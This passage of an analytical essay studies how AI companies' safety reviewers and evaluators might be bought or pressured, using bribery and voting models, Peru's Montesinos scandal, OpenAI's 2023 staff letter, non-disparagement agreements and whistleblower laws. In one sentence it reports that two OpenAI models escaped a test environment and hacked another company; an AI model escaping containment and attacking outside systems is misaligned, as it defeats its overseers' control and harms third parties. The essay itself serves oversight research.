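Disclosure is a popular remedy for conflicts of interest because it costs little and forbids nothing. In another version of the Munich experiment, clients could see whether the producer had given a gift and which product the decision maker chose. The decision makers knew this, but after a gift they still chose the giver's product 65 percent of the time, barely less than the 68 percent in the original experiment. When the giver's product was worth 6 tokens less, the share fell from about half in the original to a quarter with disclosure, though the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

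The clients could not act on what they learned. A developer's regulator or insurer could reject a report or ask for a second opinion, so disclosure to them might have more effect.

But disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about $20 when this incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. The people they advised allowed for some of the exaggeration, but not enough, and ended up worse off than without disclosure. Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect their advice to be discounted, or because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been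 warned.

Disclosure seems to work better when people can still avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. An evaluator can refuse a developer's shares, but she can't avoid depending on the developer if she needs its permission to test its model, so disclosing that dependence may change little.

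### Model access, credits and jobs

No published experiment appears to have tested whether model access, computing credits, early information or the prospect of a job changes what AI evaluators conclude. The closest evidence comes from medicine and applies to some of these inducements better than others.

Free drug samples are a rough parallel to free model access, since both let a professional use a company's product without paying. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (2017), also a systematic review, includes a study of how clinicians would treat two imaginary patients. Clinicians who had samples available had about one-fifth the odds of choosing the drug that guidelines recommended, compared with those who did not. They may have felt grateful to the companies, but they may also have chosen a drug because it was at hand.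 An evaluator who gets free access to one developer's models might become used to them in the same way. But she needs access to do her job, whereas a doctor can prescribe without samples.

Giving evaluators early information about a model is similar to a visit from a drug sales representative, who brings news of a drug as well as goodwill. The same review reports that the odds of a family doctor preferring a company's asthma drug were 2.39 times as high after a representative's first visit. This change may not be bias, since the doctor may have learned something useful. Likewise, an evaluator who hears about a model early may judge it more accurately, or may come to see its risks as the developer describes them.

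Computing credits are most like the research money that went with requests for a company's drug. Both support work that the recipient values for its own sake, so neither may feel like a personal gift. Credits are often worth far more than a meal, and an evaluator who expects to need more next year has an ordinary financial reason to please the developer. The prospect of a job that could double her salary gives her an even stronger reason. A study of gratitude would therefore miss much of the risk from these larger benefits.

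A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate gratitude from self-interest. Researchers could give evaluators the same test results to interpret, telling some that the developer had given them credits as a favour, others that the law required the developer to supply the credits, and others that the developer would decide whether to give them more. If the evaluators who received a favour were more lenient than those who received credits by law, gratitude would be a likely cause. If only the group hoping for more became lenient, securing the credits in advance would do more good than banning them. The test results should include cases with balanced evidence as well as obvious dangers, since the Munich experiment suggests that a small gift matters most when the right answer is in doubt.

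## Whether the payer can see what each person did

If the head can't find out how a reviewer voted, she can take his money and still vote against the release. Most of the prices so far assume he can find out. If he can't, his payment buys only her goodwill, and the Munich experiment suggests that goodwill may have little effect when the danger is obvious.

But secrecy also weakens the group, because her colleagues can't see her vote either. She can approve the release, tell them she refused, and keep their respect. Nor can they see who really did refuse. In Granovetter's model of crowds, nearly everyone waits for others to act first, so if refusals stay hidden, a group may never start refusing even if almost all its members are willing to. Confidential exit agreements can also hide the objections of people who resign.

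It therefore matters who sees the votes, as well as whether anyone does.

| Who learns how each reviewer voted | What the head can pay for | What might stop her selling her vote |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Her vote, or any combination of votes | Conscience and reputation |
| Only the head | Her vote, or any combination of votes | Conscience |
| Nobody | The result, or the total if he learns it | Conscience |

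The head does best when he sees the votes and outsiders don't. A company has this arrangement if its safety staff sign off on releases internally and it never publishes who signed.

### What secrecy does to the price

Suppose again that two of three reviewers must approve a release that would cost each of them $100,000. The head can buy approval for almost nothing with pivotal offers, but only if he can see the individual votes. Dal Bó shows that if the head sees only whether the release goes ahead, he must spend slightly more than $200,000. He promises two reviewers just over $100,000 each if the release happens, and nothing otherwise. Both then want the release to happen, so they approve it even though he can't see their votes.

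Paying flat fees for individual approvals would cost the payer almost exactly the same. A secret ballot therefore hurts only a payer who could have used a cleverer scheme than a flat fee. It also doesn't remove the incentive from shares in the company, which reward their owner for a release regardless of how the owner voted.

Publishing the vote total can again let the head capture the panel cheaply. Dal Bó proves that with three reviewers, the head can't capture the panel for nothing by paying according to the total. With five, the head can do it by promising Beth $10 if nobody approves or if exactly two people do, and promising each of the other four $10 if exactly one person approves. With fewer than three approvals, somebody can always earn $10 by switching her vote. At exactly three, any of the approvers can stop the release by switching. Only four or five approvals are stable, and in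 both cases the head owes nothing.

Dal Bó doubts that this would work in practice. Every reviewer would have to know all the offers and reason carefully about them, and another equilibrium can remain if reviewers choose partly at random. Either way, a panel can avoid the problem by announcing only its decision.

He then considers reviewers who want to keep their positions. If votes are public, the people the reviewers answer to can dismiss whoever approved a bad project. If votes are secret, those people can't tell who approved it, and he assumes that they replace the whole panel. The first two price columns below follow his formulas. The last shows the price under secret voting if nobody loses her position.

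| Value of her position | Price with public votes | Price with secret votes, whole panel replaced | Price with secret votes, nobody replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Almost nothing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $20,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

The risk of losing a position works like the personal cost of approving, so a pivotal offer can't cover it and, in the bottom row, buying two reviewers is cheaper than buying three.

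On Dal Bó's assumption, bribing the panel never costs the payer more when votes are public than when they are secret. The last column shows how much this depends on replacing everyone after a bad release. If no one loses her position, public votes protect the panel better than secret ones once a position is worth more than about $67,000. That column would apply to an AI company that kept its reviewers after a disaster because it could not tell who was to blame.

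This analysis explains why democracies usually hide citizens' votes and publish legislators' votes. A citizen represents only herself and has no position to lose, so she is in the top row, where secrecy raises the price from almost nothing to $200,000. Legislators may care enough about re-election to be in the bottom row, where secrecy does not raise the price. Publishing their votes lets constituents remove the members who sold their votes, so honest members should come to predominate over several elections.

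Dal Bó would still keep votes secret where members face pressure from people with the wrong interests or poor information. He suggests this as a reason for secrecy at the European Central Bank, whose board members might otherwise be pressed to favour their own countries. Publishing an AI reviewer's vote could likewise make her easier to capture if investors and colleagues who want the launch have the most influence over her career.

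A secret ballot also doesn't help if the payer has an informer. Dal Bó notes that public votes would then be better, because constituents would at least know as much as the payer.

### Landlords and voters

Chile's introduction of the secret ballot in 1958 provides some of the best evidence that hiding votes can end a payer's control. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) studies rural areas where workers depended on landlords for jobs that paid better than the alternatives. A landlord who could see how a worker voted could threaten to take the job away. Before the reform, right-wing parties, the landowners' traditional allies, had much stronger support in places where such relationships were common than in other places. After the reform, the difference disappeared.

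Bellemare's *Land and Politics* quotes a follow-up study which found that land prices fell by about 26 percent where these ties between landlords and workers predominated. Buyers had apparently been paying for control of the workers' votes as well as for the land. But some of the fall may have occurred because buyers expected the newly free voters to elect governments less friendly to landowners.

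The Chilean result supports the view that ordinary pay can control people without a separate bribe. But it counts against the idea that dependent people come to believe whatever suits their employer, because workers who had sincerely adopted their landlords' politics would presumably have kept voting the same way in secret. A developer's evaluators could similarly give one verdict under their names and another anonymously, which could help distinguish pressure from sincere bias. If the anonymous verdicts were harsher, the evaluators were probably holding back criticism when named. If the verdicts matched, the evaluators might be honest or sincerely biased, and secrecy would change little.

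A secret ballot works only if voters believe it is secret. Suppose a reviewer's expected loss from approving is $30,000, given her small chance of casting the deciding vote, and the head would take away benefits worth $50,000 if he learned that she had refused. She approves if she thinks the chance of his finding out is above 60 percent, even if the true chance is zero.

The offer of a bribe can itself make people suspect that the payer can see what they did. In *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?*, Ascencio and Chang asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine supporting one of the two leading candidates in an election. They told half of them that a worker for the rival candidate had offered them goods, and the other half that he had not. They then asked how likely it was that this worker could find out how they had voted.

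On a scale from 0 (not likely at all) to 3 (very likely), the average answer was 1.22 among people who imagined an offer and 1.04 among the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1 percent of the time. About 40 percent of those who imagined an offer thought it somewhat or very likely, compared with 33 percent of the rest. Ascencio and Chang explain that a candidate who can't check votes has little reason to pay for them, so an offer suggests that he can. In a laboratory version with real choices, people who received a bribe also became more likely to doubt the ballot's secrecy and to vote for the briber.

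The Mexican effect is modest and concerns a hypothetical offer. Surveys of real voters show a similar pattern. In a 2012 Mexican survey, 64 percent of people who had received an offer fully agreed that their vote was secret, compared with 74 percent of those who had not. These surveys can't establish the cause, because parties may have approached people who already doubted that their vote was secret.

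Some of those doubts are reasonable. *Pivotal Patronage* (Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2009) mentions early voting machines in New Jersey that made different noises for different votes, and Indian parties that had ballot boxes emptied often enough to keep a running count. Votes are even harder to hide on a panel of five than at a polling station. If all five vote the same way and the total becomes known, the head knows every vote. Under a single-objection rule, he knows that everyone approved if the release goes ahead, but he may not know who objected if it is blocked.

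### A prize for the most loyal group

A payer who can't see individual votes may still see how each group voted. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita describe a party that promises a prize, such as a new local facility, to whichever voting district gives it the most support. They call this *pivotal patronage*. A voter who is very unlikely to decide the election may still have a good chance of deciding which district wins the prize.

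Suppose an AI company has three safety teams of three people, who vote in secret on a release. The head sees each team's total. If the release passes, he will give the team with the most approvals better equipment, worth $30,000 to each member, breaking ties at random. If everyone else approves, a person who also approves gives her team a one-in-three chance of the prize. If she refuses, her team falls behind and gets nothing. Refusing would not stop the release, and it would cost her $10,000 on average.

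This incentive does not shrink as the teams grow, as long as each member expects everyone else to approve. One refusal in a team of 33 would still put that team behind the other two. The total cost to the head depends on the prize, because cash for every member becomes expensive in a large team, while one laboratory can serve the whole team.

Smith and Bueno de Mesquita work through an election with nine voters in three districts, in which the average voter dislikes the party as much as she values the prize. If the party gives every district an equal chance of the prize regardless of how the district votes, each voter has a 34 percent chance of supporting the party, and it wins 15 percent of the time. If the districts instead compete for the prize, there are three equilibria. In one, everyone supports the party. In another, each voter has a 64 percent chance of supporting it, and it wins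 81 percent of the time. In the one with the least support, each voter's chance is 44 percent, still higher than without the contest.

The model helps explain why people may vote for a corrupt party while hoping that a reformer wins. Everyone would benefit from the reformer, so each voter would like others to elect him while she helps her own district compete for the corrupt party's rewards. Some governments have used punishments similarly. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita cite Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, who withdrew housing benefits from districts that did not support him overwhelmingly.

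One known refuser can protect her team from this pressure. If everybody knows that one of the nine staff will never approve, the prize gives her two teammates little reason to approve, because their team can't match one with three approvals. The pressure on the other two teams increases. If all their members approve, each team now has an even chance of winning, so refusing costs a member $15,000 instead of $10,000. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita suggest that small differences between groups can grow into deep political divisions in this way.

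Those who think groups are cheap to buy can argue that pivotal patronage works even under a secret ballot, because the payer can reward the most supportive group without knowing how each member voted. The payer does have to hand over the prize, however. A company can easily prevent pivotal patronage among its own staff by mixing all the votes before anyone counts them. This is much harder with outside evaluators, because a developer may not know which employee softened a report, but it can see which organisation published the gentlest one and give that organisation the next contract.

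### When one accusation is not enough

People often have to decide whether to report misconduct without knowing if anyone else will. Boards and courts may hesitate to act until a second accusation corroborates the first. Pei and Strulovici (2020) show in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* that waiting for a second accusation can make every accusation less believable.

They begin with a defendant accused of two offences. There is an 80 percent chance that he committed each one, independent of the other. A court that requires 90 percent certainty for each offence must acquit him of both, although there is a 96 percent chance that he committed at least one. Some legal scholars would convict him on the combined probability.

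Pei and Strulovici object that a wrongdoer will adapt to such a rule. In their model, he has two chances to offend, with a different witness to each. A witness dislikes seeing an offence go unpunished, but the wrongdoer may retaliate against an accuser, especially if he escapes conviction. She may also have a private reason to want him convicted or acquitted, whatever he did. If conviction brings a severe penalty and the judge combines the evidence, the judge convicts only when both witnesses accuse the wrongdoer.

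The wrongdoer then commits at most one offence. The witness who sees it can infer that the other witness probably saw nothing, so she expects to be alone if she speaks. Suppose she gains $50,000 if her accusation succeeds and loses $100,000 to retaliation if it fails. She should accuse him only if she thinks the chance of a second accusation is above two in three, and the wrongdoer keeps that chance low by limiting himself to one offence.

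Meanwhile, the witness who saw nothing has reason to think that the other one saw something. If she has a grudge, she may be more willing to make a false accusation, because she expects the other witness to accuse too. Accusations therefore become weaker evidence of what happened, and offences become more common. Adding witnesses makes things worse. The judge then convicts only if all of them accuse the wrongdoer, and their combined reports become less informative.

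Judging each accusation separately avoids this. A witness's report then affects the verdict on the offence she saw, whatever other witnesses say, and the wrongdoer gains nothing by spreading out his offences. Pei and Strulovici find that a milder penalty can help an organisation that can't judge accusations separately, because a single accusation may then be enough to convict. Fewer people offend, though those who do may offend more than once.

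At an AI company, a head who expects the board to ignore a single complaint could mislead one evaluator about one test and deal honestly with everyone else. The result applies less well to a panel whose members have all seen the same alarming evidence, since each then has good reason to think the others are worried too. It is also purely theoretical and depends on a wrongdoer who plans around the rule. Still, it suggests a risk in the conditional pledge. Waiting for enough signatures protects people who refuse together, but a board that comes to expect many signatures may disregard the one person who saw something nobody else could.

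### Hiding who reported

The head may not know who complained, but he can see what the board does next. If the board investigates only after a report, he can infer from an investigation that somebody talked, and often only one engineer could have known. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) argues that an authority should therefore act in ways that do not clearly reveal whether it received a report.

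Suppose the head threatens to dismiss the engineer if an investigation begins. She stays silent, nothing happens, and he never has to dismiss her.

Now suppose the board also investigates one release in five at random. To keep his threat credible, he would have to dismiss her after the random investigations too, even though she had said nothing. If replacing her costs him $500,000, the threat costs him an average of $100,000 per release. He may decide the threat isn't worth that much, and then she can speak.

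Random investigations also give the engineer some deniability. If she reports a problem in 10 of every 100 releases, and the board investigates 80 percent of those releases and 20 percent of the rest, it opens 26 investigations, of which only eight follow a report. A head who blamed her for every investigation would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

The disadvantage is that the board spends time on harmless releases and fails to investigate some real reports. Ignoring a report is a serious problem if it concerns a model due for release the next day. A board could reduce this problem by checking every urgent report discreetly and randomizing only the steps the head can see.

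### Peru under Montesinos

Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, bribed judges, legislators and broadcasters on behalf of President Alberto Fujimori, and kept records of what he paid. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reconstructs the amounts he paid from 1998 to 2000, using receipts, testimony and his own secret videotapes, and treats the figures for judges as the least certain.

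| Whom he bribed | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | $250,000 | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 | Ten from the opposition |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | More than $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

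He haggled over each deal separately and in secret. One legislator refused $5,000 a month because he could spend it in a week, and got $20,000. Another held out for three weeks and got $50,000, apparently because her husband, a mayor, came with her.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Peru's Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to join it and five more to stay in their parties as informants. The bribes came to $300,000 a month, far less than control of the state was worth to him. McMillan and Zoido argue that the two votes beyond a majority kept prices low, because no single legislator could block him. This supports the view that a group is cheap to buy when the payer can do without any one member.

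But the price was well above zero. Legislators earned about $4,500 a month plus the same amount in expenses, so the bribes at least doubled many legislators' pay. Montesinos paid everyone for individual loyalty and, as far as the records show, did not use pivotal offers. Because he kept his offers secret, he may also have missed the discount that Louis-Sidois and Musolff found for public offers.

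The television channels support the argument for having many reviewers, provided that each one can do damage alone. A legislator who refused Montesinos's money had only one vote out of 120, but a single independent channel could broadcast a scandal to the whole country, however many others he had bought. Each channel could therefore demand a high price, much like a reviewer under a single-objection rule. This power does not account for the whole price gap, because the owners were also richer than judges and Montesinos had more to lose from bad publicity than from a bad ruling.

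Other facts support the view that dependence can achieve much of what a bribe does. By 1997, 73 percent of judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them, a kind of dependence audit reformers would recognise, and Montesinos had some power to send sensitive cases to friendly judges. Several of the channels that took his money were deep in debt, while the financially healthy newspaper *El Comercio* stayed independent. But people who signed receipts for cash almost certainly knew they were being paid, so Peru offers little support for the idea that capture is mostly unconscious.

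### How he made people keep their promises

No court would enforce these deals, so Montesinos made sure he could see whether people kept them. Legislators signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a promise to take his instructions. Party switches, court rulings and news broadcasts were all public. His contract with one channel gave him the right to review each day's news before it aired, and he said he monitored the broadcasts around the clock. He usually paid in monthly instalments, which he could stop.

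He also filmed many people taking the money. The tapes would ruin anyone who betrayed him, although releasing them would ruin him too. The tapes also protected him from Fujimori, since a president who dismissed him risked their release. The payer and the people he paid could each ruin the other, which partly answers the objection that nobody can trust a briber's promises.

Honest judges knew about corrupt colleagues but did not expose them. McMillan and Zoido suggest that they had nowhere to take what they knew, because Montesinos controlled the main television channels and could have had the tabloids slander them. Control of the broadcasters therefore made the judges easier to control. Anyone thinking of refusing him could also see what had happened to Baruch Ivcher, who owned most of the second-largest channel and later said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over its news. The government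 took away his citizenship, and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders.

The arrangement failed because of an act Montesinos could not observe. His bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape of him paying a legislator $15,000, and it reached two opposition politicians, who showed it to the press on 14 September 2000. Montesinos ordered the channels he had bought to play it down. But he had never bought Channel N, a cable station that belonged to the owners of *El Comercio* and had only tens of thousands of subscribers. It showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets. Soon the other channels broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

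This supports the view that a large conspiracy is likely to leak. About 1,600 people later faced charges over their links to the network. If one leak among 1,600 people ended the network after either three or ten years, the rate was between about 60 and 210 per million people a year. Both rates are far above Grimes's lower rate, and the higher is close to his FBI rate. But the network had lasted for years, and the leak came from an employee who handled the records, not from a judge or legislator acting on conscience.

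Channel N mattered partly because it made the corruption common knowledge. Many Peruvians already suspected it, and independent newspapers had reported it, but Montesinos could deny a written story. Once people had watched him count out the money, and knew that others had watched it too, they had more reason to expect others to join them if they protested. Hidden refusals make coordination harder because people can't see who else has refused.

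Exposure still depended on a public ready to act. Peru's economy was weak, and a plainly rigged election a few months earlier had already brought people onto the streets. In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands demonstrated, but Kuchma waited until they went home.

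## What AI companies' own staff have done

AI companies' staff have faced much milder pressure than Peru's judges did, but their choices raise similar questions about who could see a refusal and what the person refusing lost. Since 2023 they have signed several open letters in large numbers, and a few people have risked or given up shares to speak out. The reports of these episodes do not describe bribes, so they are more useful for understanding how shares, secrecy and colleagues influence staff than for estimating the price of a corrupt vote.

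### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. The staff were siding with the executive whom the board was responsible for overseeing.

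| Monday 20 November 2023 | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | About 500 | 65% |
| Late morning | More than 650 | 84% |
| 5:10 pm Eastern time | 738 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

These counts come, in order, from Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, a news report titled *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

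Employees who hesitated on Monday could see that most of their colleagues had already signed. Journalists were publishing running totals, and several employees, including the chief technical officer, Mira Murati, had posted the same slogan on X. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although he sat on the board and had helped remove Altman. It is unclear whether employees saw a list of names as they signed, or whether anyone pressed them to sign.

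Signing was also fairly safe. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI staff, and *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described the head of Salesforce trying to recruit them too. Each person could expect many colleagues to sign, and could expect a new job if the threat failed. The coordination games described earlier predict that nearly everyone will join under those conditions.

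The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Fortune (2023). The deal was due to close in early December, and the money had not yet arrived. Fortune considered the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Investors had a similar interest. Fortune's writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board.

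But the share sale doesn't fully explain why each person signed. If the letter worked, an employee could sell her shares whether or not she had signed it. Suppose she had $2 million of shares to sell, and her signature raised the chance of Altman's return by a tenth of a percentage point. Signing was then worth $2,000 to her, which might persuade her if she saw no downside, but not if she had serious doubts. More than 23 employees had presumably joined OpenAI too recently to have shares to sell, so some of the signers probably had no stake in this sale.

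Fear could explain the later signatures better than the first 500. The number of employees who hadn't signed fell from about 270 at the start of the day to 23 by the evening, and if Altman returned, he might find out who they were. Loyalty to him could explain the early signatures, but so could a sincere belief that the board had acted badly. In the letter, staff told the directors "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI." Employees could agree with that without admiring Altman, because his dismissal had surprised them.

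All of these motives were reasons to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show which ones mattered. A secret ballot held the same day might have helped. If far fewer than 97 percent had voted for the board to resign, fear or conformity would probably explain some of the signatures.

The directors held out at first, but they had too little support to make Altman's dismissal last, and he was back within days. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argues that AI staff have unusual power over their employers because so few people can build the best models. This is a problem for the company Kovarik imagined, which replaces anyone who objects, because it could replace one researcher but could hardly replace 700.

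However, OpenAI's staff in 2023 wanted the same thing as their executives, their investors and Microsoft. Staff who refused to work on a dangerous release would probably face opposition from all of them and reduce the value of their own shares. The episode shows how quickly a large group can act together when joining is visible and carries little risk, but not that the same people would unite against management.

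### What OpenAI asked of people who left

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. For many people this was worth millions of dollars. Company documents that Piper published a few days later also let OpenAI bar former employees from the sales where they could turn their equity into cash.

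Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said that the equity he stood to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later put the equity at about $1.7 million. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to speak publicly about his refusal and how much he might lose.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

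Louis-Sidois and Musolff observed that threats in general cost nothing when they work. If OpenAI had paid 100 people $1.7 million each in cash for their silence, it would have spent $170 million. By threatening to cancel $1.7 million of each person's equity, it could get the same promise from all of them without spending anything.

Secrecy about the agreement also kept former employees from helping one another. Someone who had signed could not explain her silence, so outsiders could not tell whether she was content or was barred by contract from speaking. She could not easily find out how many others wanted to speak.

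This arrangement was vulnerable because one person who refused to sign could reveal it. Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's documents were enough to end it. But nobody knows how many of the people who signed were holding back something important about safety. Many may have had nothing critical to say, and others may have signed because they could not afford to lose most of their savings.

In June 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter asking for four commitments: no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, an anonymous way to report concerns, a culture open to criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. In July, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that OpenAI's secrecy agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators.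 OpenAI denied that it had ever meant to stop staff from going to regulators, and published its whistleblowing policy that October.

### Policies and laws for people who speak up

Transformer found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific protections. Complaints went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Most staff could be dismissed at any time and stood to lose large future payouts if they were. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in late 2025. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would do the same.

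AI companies have differed in how they treat people who ask about their whistleblowing policies. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative to campaign for such policies, said one company had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

Koch wants companies to go further and publish how many reports they receive and what happened to each. Staff would then learn some of what is now kept secret. An engineer could see, without learning anyone's name, that 30 colleagues had reported concerns last year and that the company had acted on 20 of the reports. If the company had ignored all 30, she would know to take her concerns elsewhere.

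California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law specifically protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. As passed, it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. An engineer who discovered a danger while doing other work might not be covered. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Transformer, that bill defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for what they could disclose.

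A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, reached the Senate in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but according to Transformer it was unlikely to pass soon. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst, pointed out that such laws usually protect people who report illegal acts or dangers to public health, and that a researcher who fears a model might manipulate its users or escape control may struggle to fit her concern into either category. The European Union protects anyone who reports a breach of EU law, and in late 2025 it opened a secure channel for reports about AI.

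These protections make speaking up less risky for people who would otherwise expect to be dismissed. They help less when only one person could have made the report, and they can't make the company act on it. In the experience of the journalist who wrote Transformer's article, almost all whistleblowers try an official channel before they approach the press.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

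Signers could give their names or remain anonymous, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. A copy of the list posted that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them (24 percent) anonymous. The list includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

Signing carried little risk at the two companies with the most signers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the same day that rival companies' talk was full of "doom", though his own chief scientist had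 signed.

An earlier letter in 2026, signed only by verified Google and OpenAI employees, supported Anthropic in a dispute with the US defense secretary. Its original organisers worked at neither company. About half of the 450 or so signers stayed anonymous, according to Engadget. People may hide their names more often when their employer has not taken their side. But the two letters also differed in subject, and Google staff made up most of the earlier letter's signers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

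A far smaller share of staff signed in 2026 than in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count in which 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The headcounts are rough figures from LinkedIn. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the low shares do not mean that everyone else disagreed.

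The letter's wording made it easy to sign. As thezvi points out, someone could support preparing for a slowdown without thinking that one was necessary or that AI might cause human extinction. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought a badly prepared slowdown could do more harm than good. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* takes such comments as evidence that the signers disagreed with one another. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, criticised the letter for understating the danger to win signatures.

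Some signers mainly wanted to show their colleagues that they were not alone. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every company can see that the others also want to slow down. Colleagues can't see this when people hide their refusals. A worried employee at OpenAI now knows the names of many colleagues who share some of her concern, but not how many of them would refuse to work on a particular release, because signing didn't commit anyone to anything.

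Critics asked why the companies needed permission. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. The signers answered that each company faces pressure not to slow down alone. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed and later resigned, gave a less flattering explanation for the companies' support. He told an audience at Stanford that they pay "lip service to slowing down" to avoid a mass exodus of staff, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He gave no evidence about what executives intended. If he is right, staff have leverage, but their employers can satisfy them with words alone.

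### People who resigned

Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Employees had to stay for six months before any equity vested. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he therefore left with no shares and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

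His sacrifice made the warning more credible to many people, but he kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he had also accused of acting irresponsibly. When the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why, he agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money. He has not disclosed what they are worth. His case shows that a researcher who gives up one large sum on principle may still accept other inducements.

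Two Anthropic team leaders supported parts of his warning without resigning. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Nolan notes that earlier resignations had not drawn such support from people still at the company. Their posts show that staff with equity at stake could speak openly about the general danger, at least at a company whose leaders say similar things. Revealing a particular test result that management wanted to hide would be harder.

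In October David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, said he had left because the company's culture was broken. In an interview published by WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he called for the kind of redundancy found in commercial aviation, where one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. Redundancy also makes a system harder for a payer to capture, provided that each check can stop the work by itself.

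Resignations give a distorted picture of the whole staff, because the public hears from people who object publicly when they leave and seldom from those who leave quietly or stay because of the money. Leaving may also weaken the staff's check on the company by removing the firmest objectors. Coxon later said he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more influence by staying and working on safety.

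### What a warning might cost

Suppose a safety researcher earns $300,000 a year in cash and joined with a grant of $2.4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. After one year the shares have doubled in value, so she owns $1.2 million of them and another $3.6 million has yet to vest.

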